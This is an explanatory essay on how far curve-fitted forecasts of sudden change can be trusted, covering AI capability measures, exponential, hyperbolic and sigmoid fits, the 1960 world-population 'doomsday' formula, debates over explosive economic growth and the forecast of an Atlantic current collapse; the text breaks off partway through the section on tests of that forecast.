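# How much to trust trend-fitted forecasts of sudden change in AI progress

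## Curves, measures and kinds of sudden change

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by fitting a simple curve to its past values and extending that curve into the future. Demographers have used it to forecast population, and engineers the number of transistors on a chip. Researchers now use it to forecast AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field for the RAND Corporation, lists it alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and models built on computing power. The method requires only dated values and a formula, not a theory of why the values change, which explains both its popularity and most of its problems.

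Many trend forecasts predict that the trend will continue. Others predict a break, such as an explosion, a stall, a collapse or a lasting change of pace. These are harder to justify because the break either has not happened yet, so the forecaster has only data from before it, or happened so recently that few data points have followed.

### What forecasters measure

Nobody can directly measure how close an AI system is to doing a scientist's job, so forecasters pick a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for what they want to forecast. Three proxies come up often in arguments about AI progress.

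Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays experts to do tasks, mostly in software, as fast as they can, and runs the AI several times on each task. It then fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the human time, and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The hours measure the difficulty of the task rather than the AI's working time, and an AI with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for the AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so that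 the step from 3 minutes to 30 is as big as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) set out to relax this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a single capability score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. There are 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

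expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the Cs, Ds and αs together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. This method assumes that one number can sum up a model's abilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) concede in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, that this is false, but they assume it for simplicity.

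*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text. A base model is a language model after the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A token given a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum before averaging, and a token given one tenth adds 2.30, so a lower loss is better. Pretraining loss is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes it as a common yardstick for AI developers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later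 stage that teaches a model to solve science problems or write code. Because some text is easier to predict than other text, losses recorded over time are comparable only if they are measured on the same text.

### Five kinds of sudden change

People use "discontinuity" for at least five different events, and a forecast of one is no evidence for another.

A *jump in level* is a one-off gain or loss, after which the old pace resumes. Suppose a score rises by 10 points a year and then gains 5 points overnight. Every later milestone arrives six months early. This is the only one of the five that a mathematician would strictly call a discontinuity.

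With a *change of slope*, the pace changes but the level does not jump. If the same score goes from rising 10 points a year to rising 20, a milestone 100 points away arrives in five years instead of ten, and the time saved is greater for more distant milestones. Analysts call the date of either event a breakpoint. A jump and a change of slope can look identical at first. Six months after the breakpoint, a score 5 points above its old trend fits an overnight gain of 5 points and a doubled pace equally well, though the two lead to very different forecasts.

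A *pole* is the date at which a hyperbola goes to infinity. Growth gets faster and faster until then, and no earlier date need stand out. Since no population or economy can be infinite, a pole cannot be a literal forecast of the size of either. At most, it is a date by which the trend must have broken.

A *tipping point* is a threshold past which a gradual cause moves a system abruptly to another state. If someone leans slowly out of a canoe, it tilts a little and rights itself when they sit back. If they lean a few centimetres further, it capsizes, and sitting back no longer helps. Before the threshold, the tilt may follow a gentle trend, so extending that trend gives no warning. Scientists look instead for indirect signs such as critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances.

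The last kind of change is the *plateau*, where growth fades and the quantity levels off. It matters a great deal whether the limit is in what is being measured or in the test. Scores on a test with a maximum of 100% must eventually flatten, however fast the models improve. ECI was designed partly to avoid this problem by combining easy and hard benchmarks into one scale that continues after scores on any single test reach their maximum.

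### The curves

Forecasters describe most of these events with a few formulas. The simplest formula for growth is the exponential:

H = H0·e^(kt)

An exponential curve has the form H = H0·e^(kt), where H is the quantity, t is time, H0 is the value at time zero and k is the growth rate. Growth is proportional to size (dH/dt = kH), so the doubling time is constant at ln 2 divided by k. An exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

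Superexponential growth is growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. The hyperbola is the version with a pole:

H = A/(t1 − t)^q

The pole is at t1, A sets the overall size, and q, a positive number, controls the shape. To see what kind of growth this is, differentiate it:

dH/dt = qA/(t1 − t)^(q+1)

The original formula also gives 1/(t1 − t) = (H/A)^(1/q). Substituting that into the derivative removes the date altogether:

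dH/dt = q·A^(−1/q)·H^(1 + 1/q)

So H grows at a rate proportional to H raised to a power above 1. When q = 1, the rate is proportional to H squared, so doubling H makes it grow four times as fast, compared with twice as fast under exponential growth. This describes a feedback loop in which the percentage growth rate also rises as H increases.

The doubling times follow from the same formula. If s is the time left until the pole, H doubles when s^q has halved, which happens when the time left has shrunk to 2^(−1/q) times s. That doubling takes s·(1 − 2^(−1/q)). The next doubling takes the same fraction of the remaining time, so it is 2^(−1/q) times as long as the one before. For q = 1 each doubling takes half as long as the last, for q = 4 it takes 84% as long, and for q = 20 about 97%. The infinitely many doublings take a total time of exactly s, so the curve reaches infinity on a finite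 date.

As q grows, the ratio creeps towards 1 and the doubling times become nearly constant, which is the signature of an exponential. A cleaner way to see this is to fix today's value H0 and today's growth rate k, with today as time zero. The growth rate of a hyperbola at time zero is q/t1, so the pole must sit at t1 = q/k, and the formula becomes:

H = H0·(1 − kt/q)^(−q)

As q goes to infinity, this expression approaches the exponential H0·e^(kt), and the pole moves infinitely far into the future. A record that fits an exponential well will therefore also fit some hyperbola with a large q and a distant pole. Data can rule out hyperbolas with a small q and a nearby pole, but not the whole family.

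For a plateau the usual choice is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

H = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

L is the ceiling and m is the date of the inflection point, when H reaches half of L and growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. The curve satisfies dH/dt = kH(1 − H/L). While H is far below L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the equation is approximately dH/dt = kH. The early part of a sigmoid is therefore, for practical purposes, an exponential.

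Changes of slope call for the two-segment linear curve:

y = a + bt before the breakpoint T, and y = a + bT + c(t − T) after it

A two-segment fit has slope b before the breakpoint T and slope c after it, and the two lines meet at T. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses this fit for OpenAI's published loss figures. To allow for a jump as well, an analyst can drop the requirement that the lines meet. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes a version of this among its eight candidate curves, with one line for "reasoning" models (roughly, those that write out intermediate steps before answering) and another for the rest.

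Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it, and that scale is partly a matter of choice. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on the index, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon when ECI launched. If that relation holds, linear progress in ECI is the same as exponential progress in time horizon. Likewise, in its study of acceleration, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting curves, so a curve it labels "exponential" is an exponential of an exponential in hours. Two forecasters who disagree about whether AI progress is exponential may be using different vertical axes, which is worth checking first.

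### Fitting by least squares

Fitting a curve means choosing its parameters, such as k, q or T, so that it runs close to the data. The standard method, least squares, squares the gap between each measured value and the curve, adds up the squares, and finds the parameters that make the sum as small as possible. Squaring stops positive and negative gaps from cancelling out. It also gives more weight to one large gap than to several small ones that add up to the same size.

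Which misses count as large depends on the units. Suppose a curve gives 2 where the measured value is 1, and 110 where the measured value is 100. In raw units the gaps are 1 and 10, and their squares are 1 and 100, so the second miss counts a hundred times as much, although it is an error of only 10% and the first is an error of a factor of two. In natural logarithms the gaps are 0.69 and 0.095, and their squares are 0.48 and 0.009, so the first miss counts about fifty times as much.

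When a quantity has grown a thousandfold, a curve fitted in raw units is mostly a fit to the last few points. It can miss the early points by large factors because those misses are tiny in absolute terms. A fit in logarithms gives equal proportional misses equal weight, whether they are early or late. Raw units make sense if measurement errors are about the same size everywhere, and logarithms make sense if the errors are a roughly constant share of whatever is being measured, say 30%. Time horizons, which range from seconds to many hours, look much more like the second case. It is a mistake to fit one curve in raw units and its rival in logarithms and then compare their errors, because the two fits minimize different kinds of error.

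A two-segment line contains the single straight line as a special case (when c equals b), so its best fit is never worse on the data used for fitting. A smaller sum of squares is therefore weak evidence for a breakpoint until a statistical test has accounted for the extra parameters.

### Agreement on the past, disagreement on the future

If a hypothetical quantity is 1 in year 0 and 8 in year 3, an exponential, a hyperbola with q = 4 and a sigmoid with a ceiling of 40 can all pass through both points.

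| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola (pole at year 7.4) | Sigmoid (ceiling of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 22 | 14 |
| 5 | 32 | 90 | 21 |
| 6 | 64 | about 780 | 28 |
| 7 | 128 | about 117,000 | 34 |

Up to year 3, the three curves differ by at most about a fifth. If the measurement errors are that large, a forecaster in year 3 has almost no basis for choosing between them. By year 5 the largest forecast is more than four times the smallest. By year 7 one curve is nearly flat, while another will reach infinity in five months.

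One reason METR gives for not fitting a sigmoid to time horizons is that, with data from only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings. With the invented numbers, raising the ceiling from 40 to 400 while keeping the values in years 0 and 3 fixed changes the values in years 1 and 2 only from 2.1 and 4.2 to 2.0 and 4.0. A difference of about 4% in the data therefore corresponds to a tenfold difference in the ceiling. This is a reason not to name a specific ceiling, but it doesn't show that growth has none.

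Past data are even less able to rule out a two-segment curve. An exponential whose growth rate doubles at year 3 fits the past exactly as well as a plain exponential, because the two are identical until the break. No record, however long or precise, can rule out a change that starts after the record ends.

### Stating and checking the uncertainty

Any forecast made by extending a curve is uncertain in two ways. Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers in the curve, assuming the curve has the right form, and structural uncertainty is uncertainty about the form itself. If the forecaster in year 3 chooses the exponential, and the data are consistent with a doubling time of anywhere from 11 to 13 months, the forecast for year 7 ranges from about 103 to about 165. The sigmoid's forecast of 34 and the hyperbola's forecast of 117,000 are both far outside that range. The interval reported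 by ordinary curve-fitting software covers only parameter uncertainty, but readers can easily mistake it for the total uncertainty.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the time-horizon results, tries several shapes for the growth of ability, including a straight line, an accelerating curve and one with a ceiling. It finds that the forecasts depend heavily on the shape and that the data provide little evidence for one shape over another. The forecaster's prior beliefs therefore mostly determine the forecast.

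A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future outcome with a stated probability. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the median guess as 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40, so 15 to 40 hours is a 60% prediction interval. A confidence interval around a measurement instead expresses uncertainty about a quantity that already exists. METR's estimate for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At 60% confidence, that interval would span a factor of about 3, assuming a bell curve in logarithms, which is only roughly right here. Cotra's interval spans a factor of 2.7, so the uncertainty in measuring a single existing model was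 about as wide as the uncertainty in the forecast for the whole coming year.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. If someone issues many 60% intervals, about 60% of the outcomes should fall inside them; if only 30% do, the intervals were too narrow. A few misses prove little. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent 60% forecasts will have three or fewer come true about one time in eighteen. Forecasts about AI are also far from independent, since a general speed-up would make most of them wrong at once. Checking coverage requires resolved forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of them among the field's main weaknesses.

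A backtest is the nearest substitute. The analyst fits a curve to the data up to some past date and scores it on what came next. In its study of acceleration, Epoch AI starts with a minimum of four or five data points, fits each candidate curve, scores it on the later data, then adds one data point and repeats the process. It computes the errors at several horizons up to twelve months ahead, and chose six months as the main one.

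Six months is a sensible choice for a short record, but it limits how much trust a curve gains by winning. Half a year after year 3, the exponential in the table is at 11.3, the hyperbola at 13.0 and the sigmoid at 10.7. They are still only about a fifth apart, no further than they were on the past data, so a noisy backtest could easily pick the wrong one. Nobody has yet been able to score the curves on the years in which they differ by factors of ten or a thousand.

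## Population growth and the predicted infinity of November 2026

World population is a rare case in which anyone can compare an extrapolated curve with what happened, right up to the date when the curve reaches infinity. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, published a formula in *Science* that made the number of people on Earth infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the world has about 8.3 billion people. An infinite population was never possible, but the formula had fitted two thousand years of history very well, so it is more useful to ask when it stopped working and whether anyone could have predicted that.

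### The 1960 formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot gathered 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that looked copied from one another. They then fitted a hyperbola by least squares:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The first constant, 179 billion, is the population the formula gives one year before the pole. The decimals in the pole's date give the day, since 13 November falls 87% of the way through the year. The paper gave an error of ±5.5 years for the pole and ±0.009 for the exponent, and the curve typically differed from the historical estimates by about 7%. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population.

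An error of ±5.5 years is too large to justify naming a day, and David Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), takes the choice of a Friday the 13th as a joke. Von Foerster and his colleagues were more serious about extrapolating, and pointed out that the pole lay only about 4% further along the calendar than their last data point. But calendar years are the wrong measure for a growth process. Their formula gives about 95 million people for the year 1 and 2.8 billion for 1960, which is nearly five doublings in two thousand years, while the forecast required infinitely many more doublings in the next 66 years.

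As a kind of backtest, they calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the pole to within 300 years using population figures up to his own time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But all three rulers lived while the trend still held, so the exercise did not test how the formula would perform after a break. Charlemagne also didn't have these figures, which modern scholars estimated, often with a theory of population growth in mind.

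The date was also less certain than the stated error implies. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web article with an interactive version of the formula, suggests trying a pole around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17, which also fit the historical data reasonably well.

### When it failed

The table compares the formula's mid-year population figures with those in the United Nations' 2022 estimates. The growth columns give the average annual rate over the preceding decade.

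| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's error | Formula's growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | −7% | | |
| 1970 | 3.31 | 3.70 | −11% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.44 | −10% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.32 | −4% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.15 | +14% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 11.24 | 6.99 | +61% | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 28.63 | 7.84 | +265% | 9.8% | 1.2% |

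On population size alone, the formula held up for more than thirty years, and at first its predictions were too low. In 1987, the world's population passed five billion, while the formula gave 4.7 billion, and Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science* that year. Brad Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, the halfway point, although on the UN's current figures the formula's prediction overtook the actual population at about that time.

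By then the trend had been broken for a quarter of a century. Roodman notes that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Under the formula, it should have kept rising. The growth columns show the break in the 1970s, about twenty years before the head count does, because population was above the curve in the 1960s and slower growth took decades to erase that lead. Checking the growth rate as well as the level can therefore reveal a break in a trend sooner.

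A fall in births broke the trend. Women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to UN figures cited in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), the technical paper behind Roodman's essay. Roodman adopts the economist Oded Galor's explanation that as production became more technical, skills became more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on educating each one.

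Von Foerster and his colleagues had called for families of just over two children and a deliberate mechanism to keep the population steady. Their prediction was conditional on growth continuing as before, so it could be read as a warning that the world heeded. But in Galor's account parents were responding to the value of schooling, which the formula leaves out because it makes growth depend only on the number of people.

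### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's group argued that a larger human population grows faster because people can communicate and cooperate, so extra numbers make them better at overcoming nature. Animal populations competing for food in a fixed space, by contrast, grow more slowly as their numbers rise. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned the group's argument into an economic model. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, sums it up in two points: more people have more ideas, and in a world near subsistence, technology limits how many people can live.

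A simplified version takes three lines of algebra. Let P be population and A the level of technology, and let output be A·P^a, where a is less than 1 because land is fixed and extra farmers add less and less. If output per person always returns to a subsistence level c, then:

A·P^(a−1) = c, so P = (A/c)^(1/(1−a))

Population therefore grows 1/(1−a) times as fast as technology. Now suppose that each person is equally likely to invent something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology then grows at a rate g·P, where g measures inventiveness per person, and combining the two steps gives:

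growth rate of P = g·P/(1−a)

The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, which gives the 1960 hyperbola with an exponent of exactly 1. The weak point in the derivation is the assumption that people have more children when they become richer. If they stop doing so, income no longer returns to c, and new ideas no longer increase the population.

Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years and on societies that had no technological contact with one another. Among the isolated societies, those that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison is stronger evidence for the mechanism than the long-run population curve, because it uses separate societies and does not depend on the shape of a single curve.

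### Roodman's random histories

Roodman replaced population with gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. Output had slowed less than population, and he considered it a better measure of the capacity to innovate. His preferred series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, which is 4 million people at a subsistence income of $400, to $73.6 trillion in 2019. He also added chance, so that a plague or a lucky invention could shift everything that came after it:

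dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Y is output, and dY is its change over a tiny interval dt. The term with s represents reinvestment, and B determines how strongly growth depends on size. Growth is exponential when B = 0, but any positive B makes the equation tend to explode (B is 1/q in the earlier notation for hyperbolas). The term with δ represents steady losses such as wear and forgotten knowledge. In the last term, dW is a new random step at each moment, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Roodman chose the square root because it gives the equation an exact solution, and he acknowledges that this choice may misstate how random history has been.

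His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, ignoring the losses, an economy ten times larger tends to grow about 3.5 times as fast.

Such an equation produces a range of dates because simulated histories with the same start draw different random shocks, and early luck compounds, since a larger economy also grows faster. Of twenty simulated histories that Roodman plots from 10,000 BCE, one reaches infinity by 3000 BCE, and others still have not by 5000 CE. The range is much narrower when the simulations start from actual output in 2019. Half of those histories reach infinity by 2047, and the probability of never reaching it is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

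The essay attaches a 95% range of ±16 years to 2047. It is easy to read this as a range for the explosion, but it covers only the parameter uncertainty in the *median* date. Changing the data moves the median much further:

| Data fitted | Median explosion year |
|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 2047 |
| World output since 1,000,000 BCE | 2041 |
| The same, with annual figures after 1950 | 2060 |
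| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| Another economist's output estimates, ending in 2000 | 2022 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

The predicted date of the explosion depends on which quantity is used. Replacing output with population, which von Foerster's group used, delays the explosion by 128 years. Using output per person gives a nonsensical result, an explosion by 6600 BCE in the median simulated history. Roodman prefers total output because the equation describes something that society reinvests in its own growth.

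Compared with the row ending in 2000, adding 19 years of data pushed the median explosion date back by 16 years, almost as fast as time passed. This happens when an accelerating curve is repeatedly fitted to growth that has stopped accelerating. Without the random shocks, a hyperbola with B = 0.55 and a pole in 2047 would have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019 and would be growing at nearly 11% by 2030. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year.

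Roodman tested his model for this by fitting it only to data before a given date, simulating forward, and recording the percentile at which the real figure fell among the simulations. If the model were correct, these percentiles should be scattered evenly from 0 to 100. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and the four figures since 1990 were all low. Growth was therefore faster than the model predicted during the Industrial Revolution and has been slower in recent decades. These long runs of misses in the same direction look nothing like independent random errors. Roodman concludes that the model leaves a good deal out, and that nobody can yet tell whether the slowdown is permanent or a pause lasting a century or so.

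### One acceleration or several eras?

Figures for the distant past strongly influence these fits, but Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that they are too unreliable for this use. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel also fitted the growth rate as a power of population, using only data up to 1700. The exponent, which corresponds to Roodman's B, had a confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This includes zero, so the pre-industrial data do not rule out plain exponential growth. A single transition from slow to fast growth would explain the acceleration in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as a hyperbola does.

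Roodman replies that much of Garfinkel's criticism is aimed at the wrong value of B. Kremer's version, in which the growth rate is exactly proportional to size, needs B = 1, but any B above zero eventually leads to infinity. This is a fair point, and Garfinkel's interval excludes 1 but allows many smaller positive values. It doesn't save the forecast, though, because the interval includes both zero and 0.4, so it can't establish whether growth reaches infinity at all.

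In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that growth must have sped up. If the population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate would imply 13,000-fold growth over the preceding ten thousand years, which nobody believes. Christiano conceded, however, that this argument depends almost entirely on the estimate for the year 1. If the population only doubled between then and 1500, a constant rate implies roughly hundredfold growth in the earlier period, which is much more plausible. He thought that an error of a factor of 1.5 in that estimate could matter, and that real errors could easily be larger. The database from which Roodman takes his error margins gives ±75% for the year 1.

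Roodman checked whether errors in the ancient data affect his date. He scaled the oldest figures up and then down by a factor of 2.7, with smaller changes for later ones, and the median date moved only to 2043 and 2050. But this check shifts all the old figures in the same direction, so it does not test what happens if one pivotal estimate is wrong and its neighbours are right.

Christiano also objected that an account with several eras has more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola and should fit better for that reason alone. Garfinkel replied that foraging, farming and industrial economies differ so much that there is little reason to expect one equation with fixed constants to cover all three. Foragers who keep moving cannot build up much capital, while farmers can, and industrial economies run on fossil fuels, whereas farming economies relied on plants and muscle. Garfinkel ultimately rated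 the two accounts about equally plausible.

The economist Robin Hanson had already quantified the idea of separate eras in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which modelled two million years of world output as a sum of exponentials. A component that doubles every 15 years can at first be too small to notice beside one that doubles every 860 years, then overtake it and determine the growth rate of the whole economy. Four exponentials fitted the record with an average error of 1.8%, while the best hyperbola had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The exponentials had an advantage in this comparison because they use eight adjustable parameters, while a hyperbola uses three.

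Hanson preferred a version with three eras, in which extra parameters control how abruptly each era gives way to the next. The doubling times were 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. If the next era speeds up by a similar ratio, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. That range is less precise than it looks because it rests on three past ratios, one of which compares human hunters with the growth of animal brains. The timing is much vaguer. One way of counting puts the next transition in 1976, 1996 or 2072, and another puts it in 2067, 2075 or 2120.

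Hanson also ran a backtest, which few others in this debate have done. Using data up to 1900, the four-exponential model predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and actual growth was 37-fold. His preferred version predicted 22-fold growth. That version also has the economy's doubling time gradually approaching 6.3 years, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

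Roodman's other reply is that growth in separate eras could still lead to an explosion. If each new era arrives sooner and grows faster than the last, the eras themselves converge on a finite date. Hanson does not draw that conclusion. He leaves open how many faster eras could follow the next one, but thinks growth would very likely reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most.

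### What a fit over centuries supports

The long record is evidence against the idea that steady growth is a law of history. Roodman tested constant exponential growth against his model and decisively rejected it, and Garfinkel agrees that growth rates rose around the Industrial Revolution. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to continuous acceleration. Coefficient Giving's (formerly Open Philanthropy's) *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* draws a modest conclusion that holds despite most of the objections: growth has sped up before for reasons nobody fully understands, so a forecaster should give some probability to its speeding up again.

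A specific date is much harder to defend. Population growth fell below the hyperbolic trend around 1968, some 58 years before the predicted infinity. That date was an upper limit on how long the trend could last, but it was too far from the actual break to be useful for planning. Even the direction of a break is uncertain. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up to his model, the simulated economy took off as before and then collapsed.

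The case for a future explosion therefore depends more on the mechanism behind growth than on the fitted curve. Falling fertility broke the loop that Kremer described, because higher output no longer led to more people. Coefficient Giving argues that AI able to do most human work could create a similar loop, in which output buys more machines and the machines produce more output. If so, growth could accelerate again without a rise in births. Historical population estimates cannot help determine whether AI can replace human workers that thoroughly.

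## Predicting when an Atlantic current will collapse

Anyone who checked the growth rate could see that world population was departing from the 1960 formula. A tipping point may come without such a clear sign, so forecasters who want to date one have to extrapolate something less direct, such as the size of random fluctuations. The best-tested attempt is a forecast that the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) will collapse around the middle of this century.

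The AMOC carries warm, salty water north near the surface of the Atlantic and returns cold water south at depth. In the far north the water cools, becomes denser and sinks, which makes room for more warm water. Salt also makes water denser, so the circulation partly sustains itself by carrying salt north. If the flow weakens, it brings less salt and weakens further. Enough fresh water from melting ice could in principle shut the circulation down, which would cool the North Atlantic region and shift monsoons. The oceanographer Henry Stommel showed that such a system might switch between "on" and "off" modes, but according to the review *Atlantic overturning*, it is unclear whether the real circulation can.

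Instruments have monitored the flow continuously only since 2004. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic atmospheric and oceanic circulations* includes an estimate that scientists need 29 to 67 years of those measurements just to detect a decline. Climate models are the main alternative. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found no abrupt collapse this century in any of the latest generation of models, but expressed less confidence in that finding than it had in earlier assessments.

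### Why fluctuations grow near a threshold

The simplest model of tipping is the fold bifurcation, in which a stable state and an unstable one meet and disappear. With random shocks added, its equation is:

dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ)·dt + σ·dB

X is the strength of the circulation. λ, the pressure on it, starts negative and rises towards zero. A and m set the shape and position of the curve, and the last term adds shocks of size σ, as in Roodman's equation for world output.

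Without the shocks, X would stay constant at either of two values, m + √(−λ/A) and m − √(−λ/A). The upper one is stable, because X drifts back to it from either side. If X drops below the lower one, it keeps falling. As λ rises to zero, the two values meet at m and disappear. X then has no stable value and collapses.

The speed of recovery from a small shock comes from differentiating the drift, −A(X − m)² − λ, with respect to X. This gives −2A(X − m), and substituting the stable value gives a recovery rate of:

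α = 2√(−Aλ)

At the threshold α is zero, so a disturbance no longer fades at all. Nobody observes α directly, but it leaves traces in two ordinary statistics:

variance = σ²/(2α)

autocorrelation = e^(−αΔt)

Variance measures how widely X scatters around its average. It rises because each shock lingers and later shocks add to it. Autocorrelation here means the correlation between one measurement and the next, taken a time Δt later. It approaches 1 because more of each month's displacement remains the following month.

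In the Atlantic data, α starts at about 3.1 per year, so a shock shrinks to 37% of its size in about four months and the monthly autocorrelation is 0.77. When λ is three quarters of the way to zero, α has halved. A shock then takes about eight months to shrink to 37%, the autocorrelation is 0.88 and the variance has doubled. Climate scientists call these increases early-warning signals.

### From sea temperatures to a date

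Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen of the University of Copenhagen turned these signals into a forecast in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023). They needed a long record, so they used a proxy based on monthly sea-surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020. They averaged temperatures across the subpolar gyre, a region of the North Atlantic that should cool relative to other seas when the AMOC brings less heat. Then they removed the seasonal cycle and subtracted twice the average warming of the world's oceans. Earlier researchers had subtracted it once, but the Ditlevsens doubled it because northern seas warm faster than average and because a factor of 1.95 gave the best match to a handful of direct estimates of the flow from 1957 to 2004.

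They next assumed that λ stayed constant until some starting year and has since risen linearly towards zero. They did not identify λ with any physical quantity, but they noted that the logarithm of atmospheric carbon dioxide has risen almost linearly during the industrial period.

The Ditlevsens estimated the date in two ways. The first rearranges the formulas above into −Aλ = (σ²/4V)², where V is the variance, so measuring V shows how far λ is from its critical value. They measured the variance in a sliding 55-year window, found that a ramp starting in 1924 fitted best, and extended the line until it reached zero, in 2057. This is ordinary trend extrapolation applied to a derived quantity. The last window ends in 2020 and is centred in the early 1990s, so the line extends more than sixty years past its last point.

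The second method, maximum likelihood, chooses the parameter values that make the observed month-to-month changes most probable. It uses the whole equation and needs no sliding window, but the equation has no exact solution, so the Ditlevsens used a numerical approximation called Strang splitting. To get the interval, they simulated 1,000 records from the fitted equation, estimated a date from each and took the middle 95% of those dates, which ran from 2025 to 2095 in the published article. Since every simulated record came from the same fold equation, the interval covered parameter uncertainty but left out most structural uncertainty.

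The estimates from the likelihood method have changed twice:

| Version | Central date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, April 2023 | 2057 | 2034–2128 |
| Journal article, July 2023 | 2057 | 2025–2095 |
| Corrected article, August 2025 | 2065 | 2037–2109 |

The second change corrected a coding error. The Ditlevsens explain in their *Author Correction* (2025) that one step of the calculation used the wrong month's observation, and that fixing it moved the central date by eight years. They had posted corrected code in September 2024, but by then the original interval had been widely reported. In *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050* (2023), Scimex said the shutdown could come as early as 2025 and no later than 2095, although a 95% interval does not rule out a later date.

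Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen wrote that their result assumed an approximately correct model and that the true uncertainty was larger than reported. They also said that a random shock could trigger the collapse early and that the collapse might be partial. They still predicted a mid-century tipping with "high confidence", a phrase that remains in the corrected article.

### Tests on simulated records

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, objected to the model's assumptions, the use of one temperature series to represent the AMOC, and the way researchers fill gaps in old temperature data. To test the assumptions, they simulated 10,000 records from each of several systems whose behaviour they knew, then applied the Ditlevsens' likelihood method to them.

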